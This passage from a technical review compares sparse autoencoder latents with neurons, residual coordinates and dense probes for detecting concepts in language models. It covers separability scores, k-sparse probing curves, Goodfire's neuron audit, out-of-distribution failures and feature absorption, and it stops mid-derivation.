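Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared all the units of a layer instead of looking for the best one. They used Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, with public SAEs for both. They call each entry of the hidden state a "neuron", so their baseline consists of residual-stream coordinates.

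They began by listing the 80 units with the highest average value for each concept in a dataset and counting how many units the lists shared. For four parts of speech, all four lists shared about 38% of their units in Gemma, about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents, and even less in an SAE with 65,000 latents. Part of the difference may come from the method, because a coordinate whose value is high on all text will appear in every list, even if it has nothing to do with parts of speech.

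Their second measure avoids this problem, because it uses the whole distribution of a unit's values. Let $f_c$ be the distribution on texts with concept $c$, for $C$ concepts, and let $\bar f$ be the equal mixture of these distributions. The separability of the unit is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{H(\bar f)-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} H(f_c)}{\log_2 C}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The numerator is the amount of information that the unit's value gives about which concept is present, if all the concepts are equally common. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues averaged it over all the units in a layer of Gemma.

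| Dataset | Coordinates | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of names | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The square root makes the scores look closer together than the underlying amounts of information. Telling four parts of speech apart takes two bits. A unit that scores 0.343 supplies about 0.24 bits, and one that scores 0.539 supplies about 0.58.

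The latents score highest on all five datasets, but the scoring rules favour them. A unit automatically gets a score of 1 if all its activity belongs to one concept. A latent that fired on only one text in the whole dataset would qualify. With four equally common concepts, a latent that fired on two random texts would qualify a quarter of the time. Coordinates are almost never exactly zero, so they can't benefit from this rule. Wide SAEs tend to have more latents that rarely fire, which might also explain part of the advantage of 65,000 latents over 16,000. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show how much of each score is due to rarity.

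An average over units also doesn't show whether a single coordinate is enough to detect a concept, which is what a k = 1 probe tests. A layer with one perfect coordinate for each concept and two thousand useless ones would have a poor average, even though each concept could be detected from a single coordinate.

Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove concepts from the model's activity. They scored each method by the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. Setting the relevant units to zero worked better on latents than on coordinates in only 19 of 40 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Their own method worked better on latents in 38 of 40. It estimates the probability that a unit's value came from the target concept and shrinks the value by that proportion, so values typical of the target fall almost to zero and values typical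 of other concepts change little. AURA, an earlier method that weakens units according to how well they detect the target, did better on latents in all 40. Latents had an advantage only with methods that treat a unit as partly about the target, which suggests that a latent does not stand for just one concept.

### Vision models and geographic facts

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for images in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They gave a unit a high score if the images that strongly activate it resemble one another according to a separate image model. The best SAE latents scored higher than the best units of the original layer, even when the SAE was no wider than that layer. In that case the SAE had no extra candidates, so the gain had to come from the directions it learned in training. However, the measure uses no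 labels, and a set of similar-looking images need not match any concept a person would name.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) came to a less favourable conclusion in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They tried to change the country that the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, or the other way round. They trained a mask to select units and copied those units' values from a run on one city into a run on another. Four public SAEs struggled to match the hidden vector's own units, and none came close to directions that the researchers had trained with labels for this task.

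This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who also studied GPT-2 small. Their probe only needs a latent that varies with the concept, but a swap succeeds only if the selected units carry most of what the later layers use to recall the country and little of what they use to recall the continent. The mask may also select many units, so the experiment tests how well the selected units edit facts as a group and doesn't show whether one latent can detect a country.

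### How fair are these comparisons?

A residual-stream coordinate is the weakest baseline available, because rotating the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour would still change the best coordinate's score for French. An SAE rotated along with the model would keep all its scores. So when latents outperform coordinates, we mainly learn that a direction fitted to the data is better than a nearly arbitrary one.

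Neurons are a stronger baseline because the model learned their directions itself. A neuron reads the stream along its input weights, applies a nonlinearity and writes back along its output weights, much like a latent with its encoder and decoder directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for circuit tracing, the search for the units through which a model produces a particular output. They looked for causes of outputs, not labelled concepts, so the result doesn't show how well neurons detect French. But it removes one reason to assume that finding small sets of meaningful units requires training an SAE. Neurons from a single layer are at a disadvantage in probing because they compute only that layer's contribution, while the stream also contains what earlier layers wrote. A fair test would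 include neurons from several layers, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

The strongest alternative to a single latent is a dense direction, fitted with labels to all the coordinates. This is also one dimension, because a dense probe multiplies 768 coordinates by 768 weights and adds the results to give a single number for each text, just as a latent does. Kantamneni and colleagues compared latents with such probes directly. The two differ mainly in how they use labels, which determine every weight in a dense direction but only select a latent from an existing list. A latent might therefore do relatively well when labels are scarce, but only the dense direction can adapt to the concept.

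Latents also have the advantage of being more numerous. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates and 3,072 neurons per layer, and one of Gao and colleagues' autoencoders for it has 32,768 latents. The table below estimates the effect of the number of units if nothing else differs. The first column of results assumes 200 labelled texts, half of them positive, and units unrelated to the concept. The other two assume that the units point in random directions, with the same signal and noise as in the worked example on Italy.

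| Units searched | Best AUC by luck, on the texts used for selection | Best cosine with the concept's direction | AUC at that cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 3,072 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 32,768 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

These rough figures treat the units as independent. Scores above 0.5 in the first column come from luck, and such a unit would score 0.5 on fresh test examples. Having 43 times as many candidates produces a real increase in AUC from 0.70 to 0.75, which is useful but would not turn a poor detector into a near-perfect one.

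However, this calculation assumes that noise is equal in every direction, and real activations vary much more along some directions than others. An untrained direction that happens to follow a direction of large variation could do much better than the table suggests. Testing this requires running the same search on autoencoders whose directions were never trained, as later experiments with frozen autoencoders did. Without that comparison, the fact that latents outperform coordinates is weak evidence that training found the concept.

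### Goodfire's audit of neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire disputes the belief that most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, on which much of the case for SAEs depends. His audit of the open model Qwen3-32B treats a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative values as two separate "poles". He gives a preliminary estimate that about 90% of poles do a single main job, though many of them also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% combine two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

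Cammarata worked at OpenAI in 2023 on a project that could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The more serious uncertainty is what counts as one meaning, and the newsletter thezvi warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

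Cammarata's standard is generous. He describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and treats the later meanings as growing out of the first. He also thinks a famous neuron in an early image model, which fires on both cats and cars, responds to a V shape that a cat's face shares with the front of a car. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. It also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

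These may well be good explanations of why one neuron responds to such different things, but they don't make the neurons good detectors of a labelled concept. In a k = 1 probe for cats, the V-shape neuron would also fire on cars, and in a probe for "do it yourself", the neuron would also fire on "diy". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-authored the 2023 probing study, found the work interesting but thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

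Cammarata concedes much of this in a footnote. The percentage depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. But a probe also uses the weak activations. If a neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on many other ships, it may still rank texts very well, but a cut-off just above zero would produce many false positives.

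Counting by poles matters less for detection than for deletion. If the positive side of a neuron responds to French and the negative side to tax law, texts on tax law rank at the bottom for French, as they should. But deleting the neuron disturbs both concepts, even though they are unrelated.

### What the audit implies for the size of k

The Goodfire audit counts how many concepts each neuron responds to, and finds that most neurons respond to one concept or a few related ones. The number of neurons needed for a concept depends instead on how many neurons respond to that concept. Even if every neuron responded to exactly one concept, 500 neurons could respond to French.

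Cammarata's account suggests that larger networks use more neurons to represent a broad concept. He trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger versions instead had many neurons for specific cars. A probe for one kind of car would then need fewer neurons in the larger model, but a probe for "car" would need more, even though each neuron is easier to understand. Gurnee and colleagues described the same process for capital letters.

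A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November 2026. inneratom-ai (2026) describes one of its tests in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The test used a Qwen model made up of many sub-networks called experts, only some of which process a given token. The Goodfire researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero, but did not change one expert that processes every token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the companion paper also argues that most neurons fire for one kind of reason in one kind of context, and that automatically written explanations can predict when a neuron fires.

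The pseudonymous inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model has to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons in total that it had to keep about twenty times as many. It is therefore sparser only by share, and someone reading the neurons one by one will care about the number.

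The test measures how many neurons the model needs to predict the next token, which involves grammar, topic, style and much else at once, so neither figure is a k for any one concept. A model might use thousands of neurons for a token, and either one or two hundred of them might represent the fact that the text is in French.

Other researchers doubt that being able to read a model's neurons means understanding the model. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that one may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee of understanding all of it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

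One could directly test what the audit means for detection by running k-sparse probes for the concepts that Gurnee and colleagues used, on both the neurons of Qwen3-32B and the latents of an SAE for the same model. This would take fairly little work. If the neurons are as clean as Cammarata thinks, probes for narrow concepts should stop improving after one or two neurons. Broad concepts might still need dozens, with each selected neuron covering a recognisable part of the concept.

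## How detection improves as latents are added

Gurnee and colleagues found that some concepts need only a few neurons and others need many. Kantamneni and colleagues asked the same question about latents, using 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some tasks are narrow, such as whether a text mentions a living room or whether a piece of code is in Python. Others are broad or subtle, such as whether a tweet expresses worry, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a headline ran on the front page. Most of the curves keep rising as k grows. A few start high at k = 1 and stay flat, as most would if each of these concepts had its own latent.

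### Curves up to 512 latents

For their main results, Kantamneni and colleagues used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where dense probes worked best, and SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. They trained each probe on up to 1,024 examples, ranked the latents by mean difference, and doubled k from 1 to 512. The AUC on test examples rose steadily with k for almost all the datasets. Some curves jumped at a particular k, but most climbed smoothly. Detection therefore has no general saturation point up to 512 latents, although on many tasks the AUC is so close to 1 by k = 128 that later gains can only be tiny.

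Some rise in the score is to be expected as latents are added, so the size of the gain is more informative than the fact that there is one. These probes use an L1 penalty, which can set the weights of unhelpful latents to zero, so an extra latent rarely does much harm. Even a latent that is only weakly related to the label will raise the score a little.

At a given width, SAEs with a larger L0, meaning more active latents, also gave better probes. Width hardly mattered, though the narrowest SAEs did very slightly better. Gao and colleagues had found that too many active latents made single latents worse in GPT-2 small, but they saw this with 512 active latents for 768 coordinates. One of the SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used is much sparser in proportion, with an L0 of 408 for the 3,584 coordinates of Gemma-2-9B. For their later experiments, they chose the SAE with the largest L0 at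 each of three widths. They used k = 16 for probes that a person can inspect and that might overfit less, and k = 128 for the best performance.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) suggests why L0 matters. In its tests on artificial activations whose underlying concepts are known, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher recall but lower precision. The best SAEs reached an F1 of at most about 0.88 at any L0, while dense probes averaged 0.974. The same dense probes had an average AUC of 0.9999, so an AUC curve can flatten near its maximum while F1 still has room to improve.

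### From one latent to five

Several later papers report averages over the same 113 tasks for small k. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives accuracies for these tasks and for SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues whose topics include product reviews, programming languages and news. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses "whitened" activations, which are rescaled to vary equally in every direction. *Beyond SAEs*, by Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), compares seven methods, but the table shows only the TopK autoencoder.

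| Model and tasks | Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 113 tasks | Accuracy | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.806 | *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* |
| Gemma-2-2B, SAEBench tasks | Accuracy | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.871 | *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* |
| GPT-2, 113 tasks | Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.704 | 0.724 | *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* |
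| GPT-2, SAEBench tasks | Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.776 | 0.822 | *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* |
| Gemma-2-2B, whitened, 113 tasks | AUC | 0.791 | | 0.859 | *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* |
| Pythia-160M, 113 tasks | AUC | 0.72 | | 0.80 | Choi and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small, 113 tasks | AUC | 0.75 | | 0.80 | Choi and colleagues |

On the 113 tasks, going from one latent to two adds 0.019 to Gemma's accuracy, and going from two to five adds another 0.024. The second step is about 1.3 doublings, so each doubling adds nearly the same amount, a little under 0.02, and the average curve shows little sign of flattening. On the SAEBench tasks, each doubling adds about 0.05 for Gemma. The gains shrink clearly only for GPT-2 on the SAEBench tasks, from 0.076 for the first doubling to about 0.035 per doubling afterwards.

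For Gemma, one latent does about equally well on both sets of tasks, but using five removes nearly half of the errors left by one latent on the SAEBench tasks and less than a fifth on the 113 tasks. This may be partly because SAEBench combines a latent's values across the tokens of a text, while the 113 tasks use only the last token. The SAEBench tasks may also more often involve broad categories that several latents cover together, like the Romance languages in the earlier example.

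Progress on one set of tasks does not necessarily carry over to the other. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a type of SAE that outperforms the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing tasks, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

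The number of latents usually matters more than the type of SAE. In Choi and colleagues' comparison on Pythia-160M, the average AUC ranged across SAE types from 0.67 to 0.73 with one latent and from 0.74 to 0.80 with five, so the worst type with five latents slightly outperformed the best with one.

Results differed for image models, which Choi and colleagues scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure than AUC when a concept is rare. On CLIP, a model that relates images to text, an SAE type called iSAE scored 0.24 with one latent and 0.50 with five. A ReLU autoencoder on the same model scored 0.48 and 0.55. Since both use the same activations, a poor score for one latent may be due to the SAE rather than to how the model stores the concept.

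### Tasks that one latent can handle

Results differ widely between concepts, which averages don't show. For each of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues took the 128 latents with the largest mean differences, fitted a k = 1 probe to each, and kept the best. The table compares some of these single-latent probes with probes on 128 latents and with dense probes, all on the last token. The single latents come from an SAE with an L0 of 114 and the groups of 128 from one with an L0 of 408, so small differences between those two columns mean little.

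| Task | Best single latent | 128 latents | Dense probe | What the latent appears to respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Living rooms and parlours |
| Fake news | 0.968 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Conspiracy theories |
| Questions about causes | 0.947 | 0.968 | 0.984 | Questions beginning with "Why?" |
| Basketball players | 0.943 | 0.988 | 0.995 | Basketball |
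| Spam messages | 0.907 | 0.998 | 0.999 | Text messaging |
| Machine-written text | 0.816 | 0.953 | 0.975 | Punctuation |
| Headlines from Trump's presidency | 0.812 | 0.964 | 0.987 | Dates and percentages |
| Questions about beliefs | 0.638 | 0.966 | 0.985 | Status or condition in technical texts |

Detection on some tasks levels off almost at once as latents are added, while on others it levels off only after dozens of latents, if at all. With a margin of 0.05, the first three tasks saturate at a single latent, compared with either 128 latents or a dense probe. The Italy latent, with an AUC of 0.989, and a United Kingdom latent, with 0.978, also belong in this group. The task on basketball players is borderline, because its best latent scores 0.045 below 128 latents and 0.052 below the dense probe. These tasks mostly cover narrow topics with their own vocabulary. For questions about beliefs,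 the best latent does only a little better than guessing, although 128 latents come close to a dense probe.

However, detection can saturate early even when the SAE has no latent for the concept. The latent for questions about causes works because such questions often begin with "Why", and it would presumably miss "What made the bridge collapse?". The latents for fake news and spam are better described as clever shortcuts, which is roughly how Kantamneni and colleagues classify them. A latent for conspiracy theories finds much fake news but would probably miss a made-up football result.

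Latent 106376 is the clearest example of a latent that scores well without detecting the intended concept. It scored between 0.988 and 0.991 on three tasks about different news topics, and 1.000 on a task about whether a text is short. One latent can hardly detect three different topics, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it responds to text length, which happens to separate the classes in these datasets. Similarly, a latent for strings of numbers detects headlines from Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.782. In each case the k = 1 probe worked as intended, and the problem was in the dataset.

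Dense probes can expose the same problems. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their dense probe for machine-written text on millions of tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, as the latent did. They acknowledge that SAEs have a practical advantage, because public websites already describe many latents. They also see a theoretical advantage, because separate latents can reveal several independent clues that a dense probe mixes together.

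### When extra latents learn the wrong thing

A higher score with more latents means better agreement with the labels, but the labels can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in their million-latent SAE that appeared to fire on ungrammatical text. It reached an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences, such as "He will can go", that CoLA marks as grammatical.

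Three language models judged 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority vote served as a cleaner label. The vote differed from CoLA's label on a quarter of the sentences. Measured against the vote, the single latent, a probe on 128 latents and a dense probe all had about the same overall accuracy. But on the sentences where the labels differed, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by the 128-latent probe and then the dense probe.

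Since the overall accuracies were about equal, the single latent must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. The result therefore shows that a probe with more freedom also learns to reproduce the errors in its training labels, not that one latent detects grammaticality better than 128. This may explain part of the rise from k = 1 to k = 128. The majority vote is not fully reliable either, since native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

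Extra latents can also pick up quirks of the training texts that don't recur elsewhere. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts of the living-room task into French. They took the eight latents with the largest mean differences, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and then removed the least relevant latents step by step. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC on the French texts by 0.024. The same procedure raised the AUC by 0.052 on a logical entailment task, tested on a harder version of the dataset.

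A third task was to recognise politicians among historical figures. The main text reports that the score rose by 0.077 after pruning but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, which makes sense only if the score fell. The appendix confirms that it fell, since it reports that pruning failed on this task.

These gains are small compared with the drop in performance after translation. The living-room latent's AUC fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 in French. Another of the eight, described as responding to technical and computing terms, fell from 0.92 to 0.45. A latent described as responding to laboratory equipment was narrowly the best of the eight on the French texts, with 0.648. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the description is wrong or that the French texts have coincidental patterns of their own. In either case, the main problem was that the most relevant latent did not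 cover the concept in both languages, and removing irrelevant latents cannot fix that.

### Do latents help someone who already has other methods?

Kantamneni and colleagues used a procedure they call the quiver of arrows to test whether latents have the expected advantage when labels are scarce or unreliable.

Suppose a practitioner knows five ordinary methods: logistic regression on all the coordinates, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, the practitioner tries ten settings of each method, picks whichever does best on validation examples, and records its AUC on separate test examples. The practitioner then repeats this with SAE probes as additional options. The benefit of having SAEs is the change in test AUC.

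Each dataset had six SAE probes (three widths, each with k = 16 and k = 128), and picking the best of the six by test score would make SAEs look better than they are. The validation step prevents this, but an additional method can then lower test performance if it wins on the validation examples by luck. With plentiful and balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

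Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data.** They trained on between 2 and 1,024 examples. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the rule for ties favoured SAE probes. The procedure therefore chose SAE probes often, but this says nothing about their quality.
- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The procedure chose SAE probes more often at the extremes, without any average gain.
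- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. Since this also corrupts the validation labels, they compared logistic regression directly with a single probe on 128 latents. The SAE probe again had no advantage.
- **Shifted data.** They tested probes on eight datasets whose texts differed from the training texts, for example by a change of language or by the use of cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

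They repeated all but the last of these experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, using a TopK autoencoder with about 128,000 latents and an L0 of 55. SAE probes again brought no overall improvement, though they did well on a few datasets.

Logistic regression reads a single direction fitted to the task, and that direction usually detects the concept better than 128 of the SAE's directions together, so the results do not show that concepts need many dimensions. In that sense, one dimension is enough for many of these tasks, although the SAE does not supply that dimension.

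### Recognising questions that have no answer

Language or vocabulary can explain a failure like that of the living-room latent. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract concept in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used SAEs with 131,000 latents for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2. They searched for latents with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, half of which the passage doesn't answer.

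On other SQuAD questions, the best single latents had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for a dense probe and 0.5 for guessing. Heindrich and colleagues then tried the same latents on four more datasets. One contains equations, some with an unknown variable. Another contains questions about people's ages, and only some of those people are famous.

Results varied widely by dataset. Several latents and the dense probe did well on the equations, and a few latents matched the dense probe on SQuAD-style questions. The dense probe failed on the questions about celebrities, where some latents did considerably better. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions.

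Adding latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets combinations did no better than the best single latent, and some did worse. Combinations might be expected to help because different latents might respond to different kinds of unanswerable question. A curve of score against k from SQuAD alone would have wrongly suggested that each extra latent brought the probe closer to the concept.

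This has a plausible geometric explanation. Dense probes trained on different samples of SQuAD pointed in very similar directions. Single latents were only slightly similar to those directions, but combinations of latents were more similar. Adding latents therefore moved the k-sparse probe closer to the dense direction for SQuAD, including anything in that direction that was specific to SQuAD.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched directly with the other datasets, they found better latents in layer 20, which worked well for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but these were not the latents they had selected using SQuAD. They attribute the failure partly to the way SAEs are trained and partly to feature splitting, the division of one concept among several narrower latents. Their results also point to a simpler difficulty, that researchers cannot choose a latent for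 its behaviour on texts they don't have.

### One token or the whole text

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they asked readers to treat as preliminary. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the work used one artificial dataset about biological weapons, on which SAE classifiers did slightly better than classifiers on the original activations. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have access to this dataset, and they acknowledge that it could be one of the few on which SAE classifiers do better.

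Their second explanation was that max-pooling works much better for latents than for residual-stream coordinates. Bricken and colleagues used it for both, taking the highest value of each latent or coordinate anywhere in the text instead of using only the last token. Most latents are zero on most tokens, so a latent's highest value shows whether it fired anywhere. Coordinates are almost never zero and their axes are nearly arbitrary, so a coordinate's highest value over a long text carries very little information.

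Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a dense probe that can also use the whole text. It learns two directions, $q$ and $v$, and its score for a text with token activations $h_1, h_2, \dots$ is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(h_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s\cdot q}}$$

The direction $v$ measures the concept at each token, as an ordinary dense probe does. The direction $q$ determines how much each token counts, with weights that add up to 1. If $q$ matches the tokens that usually contain the evidence, the probe can ignore the rest of the text.

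SAE probes on 128 latents beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token. Max-pooling the latents raised this to 19.6%. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the dense methods could also use the new probe and each side could choose between the last token and the whole text.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60 datasets, but their results table lists 46, and the three win rates match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46. The one win with the last token appears to be on true-or-false common-sense questions, where 128 latents scored 0.708 and the dense probe 0.695. The dense probe also had an AUC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 datasets, which left SAE probes almost no room to win on those. The low win rates are good evidence that SAE probes seldom beat dense probes, but not that they do much worse.

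Pooling helped on some tasks and hurt on others. For hate speech, max-pooling raised the score of 128 latents from 0.674 on the last token to 0.788, probably because an insult can come anywhere in a post. The dense probes scored 0.722 on the last token and 0.812 on the whole text. For questions that test knowledge of the physical world, max-pooling lowered the latents' score from 0.854 to 0.790. The last token is a sensible place to look on this task because the model has to read the whole question and answer before it can judge whether the answer is right.

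Pooling therefore accounts for much of the disagreement, since max-pooling helps latents and a weak baseline exaggerates the benefit. Gallifant and colleagues had also recommended replacing each pooled latent with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, but when Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the results got worse.

The choice of token may matter even more for a single direction than for 128 latents. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested directions fitted with labels, rather than SAE latents, on datasets that mark which words express a concept. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, most tokens inside the marked passages had values along these directions no higher than those of tokens in unrelated texts, but a few had extremely high values. Detection from the last token worked about as poorly as from a random token. Detection based only on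 extremely high values anywhere in the text worked much better.

| Dataset | Random token, F1 | Last token, F1 | Highest values in the text, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Every column is for a single direction, so F1 rose by more than 0.2 without any increase in k. If latents behave the same way, some concepts that seem to need many latents at the last token might need only one or two when the probe uses the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues pooled only with k = 128, but repeating their curves from k = 1 upwards with max-pooled latents would settle this.

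## Why one latent misses part of a concept

When a latent fails to fire on a tweet labelled as worried, the latent, the label or the language model could be at fault. *A is for Absorption* removes most of this doubt by testing latents on the first letters of words, where the correct label is known ("short" begins with S). It finds that latents that look like clean detectors of a first letter fail to fire on some of the words that begin with it.

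### The first-letter task

The researchers chose tokens that contain only English letters, with an optional leading space, and put each one at the end of a short prompt. The prompt stated that "tartan" starts with T and "mirth" starts with M, then left the model to fill in the first letter of the chosen token, such as "dog". Gemma-2-2B does well on this task, so its activations must contain the letter in some form.

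They recorded the residual stream at the token "dog" and trained a dense probe for each of the 26 letters, holding out a fifth of the tokens for testing. For each letter, they looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. Usually one or two latents stood out clearly.

They repeated this for all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No SAE's best latents matched the F1 of the dense probes. At a low L0 the latents tended to have high precision and low recall, and the reverse was true at a high L0. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best L0 differed between letters, and F1 for rare letters such as Z was highest at the lowest L0 available.

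### Splitting a letter in two

Part of the shortfall comes from feature splitting, which is fairly harmless. In one SAE for layer 0, one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L", while a narrower SAE might have a single latent for both. Both latents are easy to find and understand, and a probe that uses both detects the letter well.

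The researchers detected splitting by training k-sparse probes with k from 1 to 15 and measuring how much each additional latent raised F1. For the letter L, the second latent added about 0.08 and every later one added less than 0.01. For the letter N, every additional latent added less than 0.01. They counted a split whenever going from k to k + 1 raised F1 by more than 0.03, and report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would have worked well. Letters split more often in SAEs with a lower L0.

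This rule applies to each step separately, so it can miss a gradual rise. Ten successive gains of 0.02 would raise F1 by 0.2 without counting as a split.

### The latent that misses "short"

In a layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 has an F1 of 0.81 for detecting words that begin with S. It fires on most of these words but not on "short". The dense probe detects the S in "short", and the model can spell the word, so the information is present.

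Another latent, 1085, fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. However, on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does on S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 would have.

This doesn't yet show that the model uses that contribution. The researchers therefore set each active latent to zero in turn and measured the change in

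$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_l$ is the raw score that the model gives to letter $l$ as its next token, and $y$ is the correct letter. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE did not itself alter the output. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect of even 0.5.

Latent 1085, the "short" latent, matters because the model gets the letter from its S component, rather than because it identifies the word being spelled. To test this, the researchers removed only the part of the latent's decoder direction that lies along the probe's direction, then set the latent to zero again. This time the effect almost disappeared.

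This is called feature absorption. The "short" latent has absorbed the S direction, so the S latent (latent 6510) no longer fires on the word "short". Someone who looked only at the texts on which latent 6510 fires would not notice that it misses this word.

### Why training rewards the gap

Suppose an SAE has one latent for the word "short" and another for words that begin with S. Activating both on "short" is redundant, because the "short" latent could also encode the first letter.

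| Word | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "sand" | "starts with S" (1) | "starts with S" (1) |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" (2) | "short" (1) |

If 5 of 100 S words in a text are "short", absorption reduces the count from 105 active latents to 100. The proof in *A is for Absorption* shows that this saving costs nothing in reconstruction. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The S latent reads along $s - \delta t$ and writes $s$. The "short" latent reads along $t$ and writes $t + \delta s$. On the word "short" the activation is $s + t$, the latents have the values $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

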